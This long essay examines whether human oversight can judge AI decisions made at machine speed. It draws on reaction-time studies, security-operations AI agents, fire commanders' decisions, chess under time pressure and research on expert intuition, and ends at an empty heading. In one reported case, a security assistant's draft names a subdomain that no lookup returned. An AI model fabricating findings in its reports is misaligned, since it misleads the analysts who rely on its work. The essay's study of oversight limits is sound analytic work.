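# Can oversight evaluate decisions made faster than deliberation allows?

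## Which decisions are faster than deliberation?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means that people, or tools acting for them, judge what an AI system does and can correct it. For example, a bank employee might review a model's loan refusals, or a program might screen an AI agent's commands for the bank and block the harmful ones. Judging usually takes deliberation, the slow, effortful work of comparing options or checking an answer step by step. Many AI decisions leave little room for it. Software can block a payment before anyone looks at it, and a neural network can return a verdict without an explanation.

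People use "fast" to describe two different problems. A *machine-speed decision* is over before a person could notice it, understand it and respond. *Unwritten reasoning* is computation inside a model that leaves no readable steps in its output, however long it took. More time would solve the problem with machine-speed decisions, but it would help much less with unwritten reasoning, because a reviewer given a month would still have no steps to read.

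Writers on "meaningful human control", a principle that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, tend to mention speed and opacity together. Liu and Xu (2025) observe in *Human-controllable AI* that autonomous systems operate faster than humans can react and that their decisions are often hard to understand, and conclude that direct supervision becomes impossible. But the account of control they adopt from earlier work requires both that a person can make an informed choice and that they have adequate time to make it, and a system can deny people one of these without denying them the other.

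### Time to respond, and something to read

*Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) describes a system that acts too fast for people to stop it, but whose decisions are fairly easy to check afterward. It scans the devices on a network for security flaws and sorts each flaw into one of four bands. If a flaw is severe and attackers already exploit it, or probably soon will, the system puts it in the top band and isolates the device. The scan takes a while, but once the system has assessed the flaw, the isolation takes effect within milliseconds, without human approval. An administrator can later open the incident record, look up the flaw and check whether it belonged in the top band. She can also question the rule itself, which treats a flaw as exploited when there is no information either way.

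An image classifier that marks a chest scan as suspicious presents the opposite problem. The radiologist may have a week to study the scan herself before the patient's next appointment, but the classifier gives her only a score, and more time won't show her the reasons behind it.

Some systems have neither problem. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one, an assistant that researchers built for a university's security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. The assistant looks up records about an alert and drafts a report, and the analyst's screen shows every reasoning step and raw result. It cannot change anything on the network, and the analyst decides what to file. This makes oversight easier, but errors can still be hard to spot. In one of the 108 cases that the researchers analysed, the draft named a suspicious web subdomain that no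 lookup had returned. The name looked like any other finding, and the analyst discovered that it was fabricated only by asking where it had come from.

The hardest case combines both problems. Suppose a company runs a network-defence agent, a neural network that monitors internal traffic for signs that an intruder has taken over one of the company's computers. When the agent classifies a computer as compromised, it disconnects it from the network 300 milliseconds after the first suspicious signal. It records the classification and the time, but no reasons.

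### Three hundred milliseconds

The agent is an illustrative example and is quick by current standards. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) timed the sequence from an event on the network to its containment. The sequence took 2 seconds in a synthetic test and 15 seconds when adjusted for real networks and hardware. The containment step took 6 of those 15 seconds.

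People compare best with the agent's 300 milliseconds on simple reaction time, in which a person waits for one known signal and gives one known response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. So a person with a finger already on the button could react slightly sooner than the agent, provided there was nothing to decide.

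People are too slow once the task includes even a trivial decision. In a companion experiment, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue letter P and another for anything else, such as an orange P or a blue F. They took 550 milliseconds on average and still pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. They had practised, were sitting in a quiet room and knew that another letter would appear within a couple of seconds, so they were in a better position to respond than an analyst halfway through a night shift.

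Reading is even slower. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person takes about 15 seconds to read a 60-word log entry and reads roughly one word in 300 milliseconds. Log entries probably take longer because they consist largely of addresses and codes.

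Checking an alert takes much longer than reading it. In the university's operations centre, the median time from loading an alert into the assistant to closing the case was 11.5 minutes, and the middle half of cases took between about 7 and 28 minutes. These times include interruptions, so they overstate the effort, but the analysts also had the assistant's help. The analysts estimated that working by hand took from 8 minutes for a routine case to an hour for a novel one. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 20 minutes for a serious alert at a large internet company. This is weak support, because it rests on a questionnaire that ten practitioners filled in, with 1–10, 10–30 and more than 30 minutes as the possible answers.

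A proper check helps partly because human reviewers know things that are missing from the data available to the machine. The university's assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one pattern, a kind of encrypted tunnel that looks odd in isolation. The analysts knew that students on a campus network routinely set up such tunnels, but that fact was not in any database the assistant could query.

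Eleven and a half minutes is 2,300 times as long as 300 milliseconds. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI models, uses a similar ratio to define the time-criticality of an action, comparing the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter than the review time, having a person approve each action is not an option, and an organisation must either let the machine act within limits or leave the action unautomated. Ghanem adds that an approver without enough time for the decision should not count as oversight.

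Whether a decision happens at "machine speed" therefore depends on the check it calls for. If the agent were slowed to 15 seconds, an analyst could finish reading the log at about the moment the computer went offline. A proper check would still take about 46 times as long as the 15 seconds available.

Whether the company needs an agent this fast depends on how fast attackers move. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on autonomous cyber defence, reports that intruders now take 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they enter to a second one, and that the fastest on record took 27 seconds. It also cites a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an autonomous system of AI agents carried out thousands of actions at machine speed. An analyst who starts at once can often finish a check within 29 minutes, but nobody can finish one in 27 seconds, which is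 still 90 times as long as the agent takes.

Analysts seldom start reviewing an alert at once. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) fed a language model's verdicts on 73 attacks into a simulator. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 of the attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes, which would leave no margin against the average intruder. When the system could isolate a computer based on the model's verdict, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defenders contained only 17 attacks because the model had classified others as harmless. The system also took 16 actions a day, two of them against innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. The review delays came from an assumed distribution, so the exact times deserve less weight than the direction of the tradeoff. Somebody has to be able to judge whether faster containment justifies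 the missed attacks and wrongful isolations.

### What the agent leaves out

The agent's silence is connected with its speed. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and one run through these layers is called a *forward pass*. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, called the *chain of thought*. This helps the model because each new pass can use the text already written. The chain of thought may not include everything that led to the answer, but a reviewer can examine it.

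Models take time to write out their reasoning. The system that Li and colleagues built investigates an alert by querying logs, examining the results and choosing what to query next. With its best-performing model, it needed about three minutes per case. An agent with 300 milliseconds to answer has time for only one or a few forward passes. Researchers have found that models can still work out a nontrivial amount this way, so the absence of written steps does not show that the problem was simple.

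The difference also matters for training. *Outcome supervision* gives a model feedback only on its final result, while *process supervision* gives it feedback on the steps it took to get there. A teacher who sees only "398" as the answer to 17 × 24 can mark it wrong. If the pupil has written 340 + 58, the teacher can see that 17 × 20 is right and that 17 × 4 should have been 68. For the network-defence agent, outcome supervision would mean scoring its verdicts on cases where investigators later established whether an intruder was present. Process supervision would mean scoring each inference behind the verdict, but the agent doesn't write any inferences down.

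Psychologists have long studied a similar division in people. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out the usual vocabulary. System 1 covers mental operations that are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless. System 2 covers those that are controlled, voluntary and effortful, such as working out 17 × 24. The paper defines an intuition as a judgement that comes to mind on its own, without awareness of the cues that prompted it. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts who decide well under pressure. Klein's recognition-primed decision model involves both systems. System 1 brings a plausible action to mind, and the expert then uses System 2 to imagine carrying it out.

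Research on people is useful here because hospitals, fire services and armies have had to decide for generations when to rely on quick judgements that the people making them cannot explain, and psychologists have tested when doing so works well.

The comparison between a network's fast decisions and human intuition has a serious weakness. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A network instead runs its input through millions or billions of numerical weights set during training. Networks can reproduce some of their training examples, but an agent's speed is no reason to assume that it recalls an earlier break-in and notices that this one is similar. A forward pass outwardly resembles System 1 because it quickly produces a single answer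 without reasons, but that is a poor basis for supposing that the network has learned the cues an expert would have learned from the same cases, or that it will go wrong where an expert would.

### Where oversight can act

A person cannot evaluate the agent's decision in the 300 milliseconds it takes, but people can influence it beforehand. During training, developers can choose the cases the agent learns from and how to score its verdicts. Before any alarm, the company can decide which computers the agent may cut off and for how long. Ghanem calls such a class of pre-approved actions an action envelope and makes a named person accountable for it.

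Whether a supervisor can intervene during the action depends on what counts as the action. She can't stop a single disconnection in time. But the agent works all day, and a computer it disconnects stays disconnected until someone or something reconnects it. If she sees half the accounts department drop off the network, she can halt the agent and restore the machines, even though she was too late to prevent any of those disconnections.

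Analysts have time to review the agent's decisions afterwards. At the simulated rate of 16 isolations a day and 11.5 minutes per check, one analyst could check them all in about three hours. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different settings, but a small team could handle the work. The checks would establish whether each computer had an intruder on it. It is harder to establish why the agent isolated it, because the agent left no account of its reasons.

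## How do experts decide well in seconds?

Like the network-defence agent, fire commanders often act within seconds and can't say afterwards how they knew what to do. In 1985 the US Army, whose officers also have to make tactical decisions quickly, hired Gary Klein's research firm to find out how the commanders do it. The resulting report, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), helped to found *naturalistic decision making*, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings.

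Klein and colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one option. Most theories of the time held that people make decisions by listing the options, scoring each one on everything that matters, and picking the one with the highest total. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this in front of a burning house. They guessed that commanders would narrow the choice to two options and compare those, and they thought even that was a radical idea.

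### Twenty-six officers and 156 decisions

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average and at least 12 each. Officers described difficult incidents from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through each incident, building a timeline and asking what the officer had seen, known and considered at each stage. The 32 incidents were mostly fires, with two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else.

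The officers rarely felt they were making a decision in these moments. They usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes had to suggest an option themselves.

The researchers estimated that the officers made 132 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute, and many of those in under 30 seconds. In 127 cases (81%), the officer matched the situation to a familiar pattern and knew what to do. In 18 cases, the officer consciously compared options, although the report's discussion section gives this number as 16 without explaining the difference. In the remaining 11, the officer found no familiar pattern that fit and had to invent a course of action.

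Even the comparisons were simple. One commander needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what was left of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular fires they remembered, but found only three examples, which they counted among the 127. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen in a fire, and moved the crowd back. Usually the officers had seen so many similar fires that no single one stood out.

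Some of what they had learned from those fires was very specific. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn whitish, which should have happened within a minute if the water was reaching the base of the fire. The colour didn't change, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Then firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy. Inexperienced people think every roof feels spongy, so he went up to feel it himself, then ordered everyone off.

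A similar expectation may have saved the lives of another crew. Their officer led them into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and within a minute of his order the floor collapsed.

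The officer attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch among the heat, the noise and the effect of water, which went together in the fires he knew but not in this house. He could tell that something was wrong without knowing what. Knowing only that much can also be enough for someone overseeing an AI system, if she can halt it and halting does little harm.

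### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues summarised their findings in the *recognition-primed decision* (RPD) model, which begins with recognition. Herbert Simon defined intuition as recognition, and thought it no more mysterious than recognising a friend's face. People know at once who it is, but would struggle to list the features they recognised.

In the RPD model, a commander who recognises a situation as typical also knows roughly what is causing it, what he can hope to achieve, which cues to watch and what should happen next. A usual response comes to mind, often followed by a second. He carries out the usual response immediately if he has no time to think, but if he has time, or if something seems odd, he first imagines carrying it out. He goes ahead if the imagined action works, adjusts it if it nearly works, and tries the next response if it fails. Meanwhile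 he keeps comparing events with his expectations, and when they don't match, as in the house with the basement fire, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

One commander went through most of these steps in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign, where two of his crew were holding on to her. He first thought of the standard Kingsley harness. It fastens from the front and she was face down, so he imagined moving her into position and realised that this would endanger her and the crew. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back. He next considered a Howd strap, which is also standard, but it attaches from the front too, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to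 ladders. These can go on from behind and have only one buckle, so he called for a ladder belt.

At no point did he compare two of these options with each other. He considered each in turn and asked whether it would work.

This method finds an acceptable option, but not necessarily the best one. Simon called such a search *satisficing*. The ladder belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. She survived because a second crew had raised a ladder beneath her and caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. He hadn't considered it because firefighters had stopped thinking of ropes as rescue equipment.

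Imagining an action can also give an expert the confidence to depart from procedure. At a car crash, firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter that their standard procedure required. The officer in charge noticed that the crash had severed the car's roof supports. He pictured his crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle at which they would turn him. He ran through it at least twice, found no problem, and gave the order, which worked.

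Recognition fails when an expert has seen nothing similar before. The longest incident in the study was a fire at an oil pumping station, where oil from a ruptured storage tank burned with flames more than 50 feet high. The fire companies came from six small towns, and none of the firefighters had experienced anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," the commander recalled. They argued for two days and took the third day off to plan. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they had called in consultants who knew fires of this size and could see immediately what to do. Eight of the study's 18 conscious comparisons came from this one fire. A security analyst who has closed thousands of routine alerts might be just as lost the first time she faces an attack run by AI agents.

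Klein and colleagues also suggested that, under time pressure, a display that lists options will go unused or make commanders' decisions worse, while one that helps commanders understand the situation will improve their decisions. They didn't test this prediction, but it is relevant to the design of any screen that gives a person seconds to approve or stop a machine's action.

### How far to trust the interviews

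The study's evidence is weaker than its precise counts suggest, because the officers were recalling past events, and about a third of the incidents had happened more than three years earlier. People also often give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking. As a precaution, the interviewers looked first for signs that an officer had weighed up options and accepted another description only when they found none. They also picked difficult incidents, which should have made comparisons between options more common. Still, an officer who briefly considered and dismissed an alternative might well have forgotten it by the time of the interview.

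The timings are rough as well. When an officer said he had acted "immediately", the researchers recorded it as less than a minute. More importantly, they estimated only the time taken to choose a course of action, leaving out the time spent understanding the situation, which they acknowledge was often the most important part. Analysts in the university's operations centre took 11.5 minutes per alert, but that included finding out what had happened. The fireground figures therefore give no reason to think that an experienced analyst could do the whole job in under a minute.

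Classifying the decisions also took judgement. Team members criticised one another's coding but never measured how often two people working separately would agree on a decision's category.

The most serious gap is that Klein and colleagues did not measure whether the commanders' decisions were correct. They wanted to know how commanders decided, and they mention finding some errors of judgement along the way. Their results are much stronger evidence of how experts decide quickly than of how well they decide, and they themselves presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

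Later researchers relied less on memory. *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015) used first-person video from UK fire service incidents, which was independently coded and also used to prompt the commanders' recollections. The commanders departed markedly from the decision procedures behind their official guidance, much as Klein would have expected.

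But the departures weren't necessarily an improvement. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the commanders tended to act without an explicit plan, and that the researchers worried a cue might trigger an action that didn't suit the overall mission. In a follow-up experiment, Cohen-Hatton and Honey trained commanders to consider their goals, the likely consequences and the balance of risks and benefits. The trained commanders were more likely to form a plan before acting, and they responded to unexpected events just as quickly. So lack of time can't be the only reason commanders had skipped planning.

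### What time pressure costs

It is hard to measure how much worse fire commanders decide when they hurry, because there is no known right answer to compare their decisions with. The effect of hurrying is easier to measure in chess, where players compete under different time limits and computer programs far stronger than any human can grade their moves. Players also have numerical ratings based on their results, with beginners below 1,000 and grandmasters usually above 2,500.

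In an early test, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) had three chess masters and three weaker players play both ordinary games and blitz, a very fast form of chess. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz, but the masters' moves hardly suffered. This is what one would expect if masters mostly recognise good moves and weaker players have to work them out.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) found a flaw in this test. Chess experts assigned the grades subjectively, and in the ordinary games their grades did not distinguish the masters from the weaker players, even though a master should win almost every game between them. A measure that misses such a large difference in skill could also miss the effect of time pressure.

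Chabris and Hearst used a computer to count serious blunders by top grandmasters. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds a move. Chabris and Hearst called the decline in play substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters more to experts than Simon and his followers had claimed.

Fernand Gobet, who had worked with Simon on chess, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, he wrote that thinking time had fallen more than sixfold, while blunders had risen by only 36.5%. He argued that blunders should have risen much more if chess skill consisted mainly of calculation. He added that nobody could say whether the increase was large without comparable figures for weaker players or a numerical prediction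 from one of the theories.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory that experts rely on recognition. But for someone deciding how long to give a human reviewer, the size of the loss matters more than its explanation. Counting blunders probably understates that loss because, as Gobet himself pointed out, strong players often lose games through many small errors.

Vidulich and Tsang measured errors of every size in the games of 20 grandmasters who had faced the same opponents in a standard tournament and a blitz tournament in the Dutch city of Wijk aan Zee. The players had an average of three minutes a move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. The researchers compared each move with the computer's best move and expressed the difference in pawns, the usual unit of advantage in chess. The average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 pawns in standard games to 0.38 in blitz,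 and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) asked 34 chess players for their first idea in four positions, then gave them time to improve on it. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to write down other candidates and four more minutes to settle on a final answer. The ten masters, all rated 2,400 or higher, did not measurably improve with the extra time, and their first candidate was on average better than their second or third. The weaker players did improve, but the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. With ten masters and four positions, the study could also easily have missed a modest benefit to the masters.

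*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 92 weaker players. They kept their first move as their final choice in only 37% of cases, and their first ideas weren't reliably better than their later ones. The paper concludes that the intuitive choices were no worse than the deliberate ones. This is hard to accept, because experts gave an average grade of 2.32 to the moves players chose under time pressure and 2.93 to the moves they chose without it.

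A strong player's first idea is often good enough when the position is easy, and extra time helps most when it is hard. Vidulich and Tsang describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues (2012) in which players thought aloud for up to five minutes. The stronger players stuck with the first move they mentioned in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the difficult ones. Their final moves were better than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions.

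### Fast moves and short deadlines

A much larger study at first seems to contradict this. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals rated at least 2,500 and found that players were more likely to choose the computer's best move when they moved quickly. In classical games, the chance of finding the best move was about two percentage points lower for each additional minute of thought. An earlier version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), found the same pattern in about 80,000 moves.

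The economists compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result does not reflect better players being faster. It also held after they controlled for the time left on the clock, the amount of computation the position required, and how much better the best move was than the second best.

*Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university, LMU Munich, has the headline "The faster the better". In it, Sunde says that if the measurable difficulty stays the same, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". A reader could easily take this as advice to hurry.

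The players chose how long to think, and they moved quickly when the right move seemed obvious and slowly when they were stuck. A long think is therefore a sign that the player found the position hard, perhaps in ways that the computer's measures of difficulty don't capture. Sunde and colleagues interpret their result this way. The result doesn't show that the players would have chosen better moves by thinking less.

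The same data contain some evidence against hurrying. Among moves that took equally long, players were slightly more likely to find the best one when they had more time left on the clock. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with more time may have been under less stress.

Vidulich and Tsang separated fast moves that players chose to make from those forced by time pressure. They examined 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. From move 21 to move 35, moves that took less than a minute weakened the player's position less on average than slower moves did. From move 36 to move 40, as the deadline approached, the average damage from fast moves rose sharply and exceeded that from slow ones. Fast moves were also much worse when players had five minutes or less left than when they had more time. However, players can think during their opponent's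 turn, so some moves that looked instant may have followed several minutes of calculation.

The champions were good at judging when they could safely move quickly, and surgeons seem to have a similar skill. Vidulich and Tsang cite a study by Moulton and colleagues (2010), which found that surgeons slowed down or stopped when they reached a difficult part of an operation or met something unexpected. Some also turned off the music or asked colleagues to stop talking. A surgeon who had to keep to a fixed pace couldn't slow down when the operation became difficult.

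However, deliberation doesn't always take long. In 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger had less than four minutes between losing engine power and landing his airliner on the Hudson River. He had never practised a water landing, because the simulators couldn't reproduce one, but he still considered several options before choosing the river. An expert can think through a few possibilities in four minutes, but can't think through even one in 300 milliseconds.

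### A model of speed and accuracy

A simple mathematical model, the *drift-diffusion model*, helps show how quick decisions can be the best ones even though rushing makes decisions worse. In this model, a person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to settle on one.

A decision can be modelled as a marker that starts halfway between two lines, a distance *a* apart. The person answers correctly if the marker reaches the upper line first and incorrectly if it reaches the lower line first. The marker drifts upwards at an average speed *v*, while random noise of strength *s* moves it up and down. After time *t* it has moved *vt* + *sB*(*t*), where *B* is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical description of random movement.

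A high *v* means that the problem is easy for this person, since the evidence clearly favours the right answer. A high *a* means that the person is cautious and waits for more evidence before answering. The chance of being right and the average time taken are:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*va*/*s*²))

Mean time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1 as its input grows. With *s* set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give the following results for an easy problem and a hard one, at two levels of caution.

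| Problem | Caution | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*v* = 2) | Low (*a* = 1) | 88% | 0.19 |
| Easy (*v* = 2) | High (*a* = 2) | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hard (*v* = 0.5) | Low (*a* = 1) | 62% | 0.24 |
| Hard (*v* = 0.5) | High (*a* = 2) | 73% | 0.92 |

Waiting for more evidence improves accuracy by 10 or 11 percentage points on each problem. But the hard problem takes longer and leads to more mistakes at either level of caution, so someone who looked only at the times and results would correctly observe that the slower decisions were worse.

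Making up for a problem's difficulty takes a lot of extra time. Accuracy depends on *v* times *a*, so to get the hard problem right 88% of the time, a person would need to raise *a* to 4. That would take 3.05 units of time on average, 16 times as long as it takes to reach the same accuracy on the easy problem.

The pattern in the table appears because the table mixes easy and hard problems. Sunde and colleagues controlled for the difficulty they could measure, but slower moves were still worse. They argue that the standard model can't account for this, and prefer a version in which the player begins unsure how much better one move is than another. Players who see strong evidence early stop early and are usually right. A player who is still undecided after ten minutes probably has only weak evidence.

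Suppose a company's security analysts face equal numbers of easy and hard alerts and work at the high caution setting in the table. They get 86% of the alerts right, and their quick decisions are more accurate than their slow ones. Their manager notices this and presses them to work faster, so they settle for half as much evidence (*a* = 1). The average time per alert falls by about 70%. Their quick decisions are still more accurate than their slow ones, but they now get only 75% of the alerts right.

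## When does a fast judgement deserve trust?

Klein found out how fire commanders decide quickly, but he did not measure how often they were right. Other psychologists had been measuring the accuracy of expert judgement since the 1950s, and their results were much less flattering to the experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas forecast outcomes such as how well students would do and whether patients would turn violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had.

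Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish clinical from mechanical prediction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks a case over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the data, so the same data always produce the same answer.

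*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in health and human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein count 136 studies in this review. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and their advantage held regardless of how experienced the clinicians were. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which many of them would have considered their best source.

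Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He watched each candidate in field tests, interviewed him, and felt that he knew how the man would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman named this feeling the *illusion of validity*.

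Klein and his colleagues kept finding experts whose confidence was justified. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. By asking them about particular babies in detail, the researchers identified a range of signs, including some that were not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

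The two traditions also set different standards. Researchers in naturalistic decision making usually compare a professional with the best people in the same job, who are often identified by their colleagues. Researchers in Meehl's tradition, *heuristics and biases*, compare the professional with the best possible use of the available information. Suppose a novice makes the right call 60% of the time, an experienced clinician 70% and a formula 75%. Klein would call the clinician an expert and Kahneman would call her judgement suboptimal, and each would be right by his own standard.

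The better standard for oversight depends on who or what would otherwise decide. If a company can replace an analyst's quick call only with a junior colleague's, it matters little that an ideal formula would beat both. Colleagues' opinions of the analyst are weak evidence for comparing the analyst with either alternative. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise and warn against judging experts by their style of reasoning instead.

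### Three conditions for skill

Kahneman invited Klein to work out with him where expert intuition succeeds and where it fails. The work took six or seven years, and Kahneman recalls in *Adversarial Collaboration* that both had to overcome objections from their own camps. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only in a high-validity environment, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

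An environment has high *validity* if cues that someone could identify, at least in principle, have a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. An expert can use these cues without being able to name them, as people do when they recognize a friend's face.

A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn to recognise them. A trader probably can't use public information about a company to predict how its shares will do, because the price would already reflect anything useful. An environment can be valid, with reliable cues to learn from, even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she gets better at recognising favourable bets because the cards follow stable odds.

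In a *zero-validity* environment, outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein put the future prices of individual shares and long-term political forecasts in this category. They cite a study in which Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They explain this by pointing out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been conceived as a girl, which would have made the twentieth century very different in ways nobody could specify.

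A *wicked* environment is more dangerous, because people learn something false from it. Robin Hogarth, who introduced the term, gives the example of an early twentieth-century hospital physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. He had plenty of practice and clear, always encouraging feedback, so anyone who checked only his success rate would have considered him a brilliant diagnostician.

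*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a later paper, widened the idea to cover any mismatch between the situations people learn from and those where they apply what they learned. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) uses it to discuss who is to blame for accidents. In a kind environment, where the two match, an operator's mistake can reasonably count as human error. In a wicked one, even a flawless operator will make mistakes, because the risks lie outside her experience. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl. Dyatlov asked how the operators could have compensated for design faults nobody had told them about.

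Brooker adds that attackers try hard to make computer security wicked. The job can also mislead people without any such effort. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert as harmless, the intruder stays hidden and she may hear nothing for months, but if she wrongly cuts off a colleague's computer, he will call within minutes. After a few years she will probably be very good at avoiding complaints, and she may believe she is equally good at spotting intruders.

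### Confidence is a poor guide

An intuitive answer can come to mind whether or not the person has any skill. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking the sum takes a few seconds, yet about half of students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

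People often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Kahneman and Klein describe a student, Julie, who could read fluently at four, and ask what her average grade will be when she graduates from university. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They rate her reading and convert that rating into a grade, ignoring how weakly early reading is related to university grades.

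Wrong intuitions come to mind as easily as a chess master's good moves, and people can't tell by feel whether an intuition comes from long experience or from a shortcut. They tend to feel sure when their information fits together well, even if it is poor. For example, three warnings on an analyst's screen may convince her that a computer is infected. If all three came from one faulty sensor, the repetition made the story more coherent but added no evidence.

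Real experts have the same problem at the edges of their expertise. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts largely because they had studied different fields. His review found real expertise in test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and chess masters, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and consider it the rule. For example, an auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

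Kahneman thinks that fractionated expertise helps explain overconfidence. A financial analyst may know a company thoroughly and get regular confirmation that her short-term judgements are good. She gets much less feedback on her long-term judgements, and it is late and ambiguous. So she carries her confidence over from the short-term judgements to the long-term ones. Klein's experts seem less prone to this, perhaps because a mistake can hurt them. Klein observes that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their own field.

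Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring how sure the judge feels and asking about the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning it. This is useful for oversight because nobody needs to know the reasons behind the judgement. Even if a nurse can't name one sign of infection, a hospital can ask how many infected babies she has cared for, how soon she learned whether she was right, and whether infection gives early signs at all. The same questions apply to a supervisor who wants to halt an AI system on a hunch, but they have to concern the particular task. Ten years of closing routine alerts is weak evidence that a supervisor can guess what an intruder will do next.

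### The lens model

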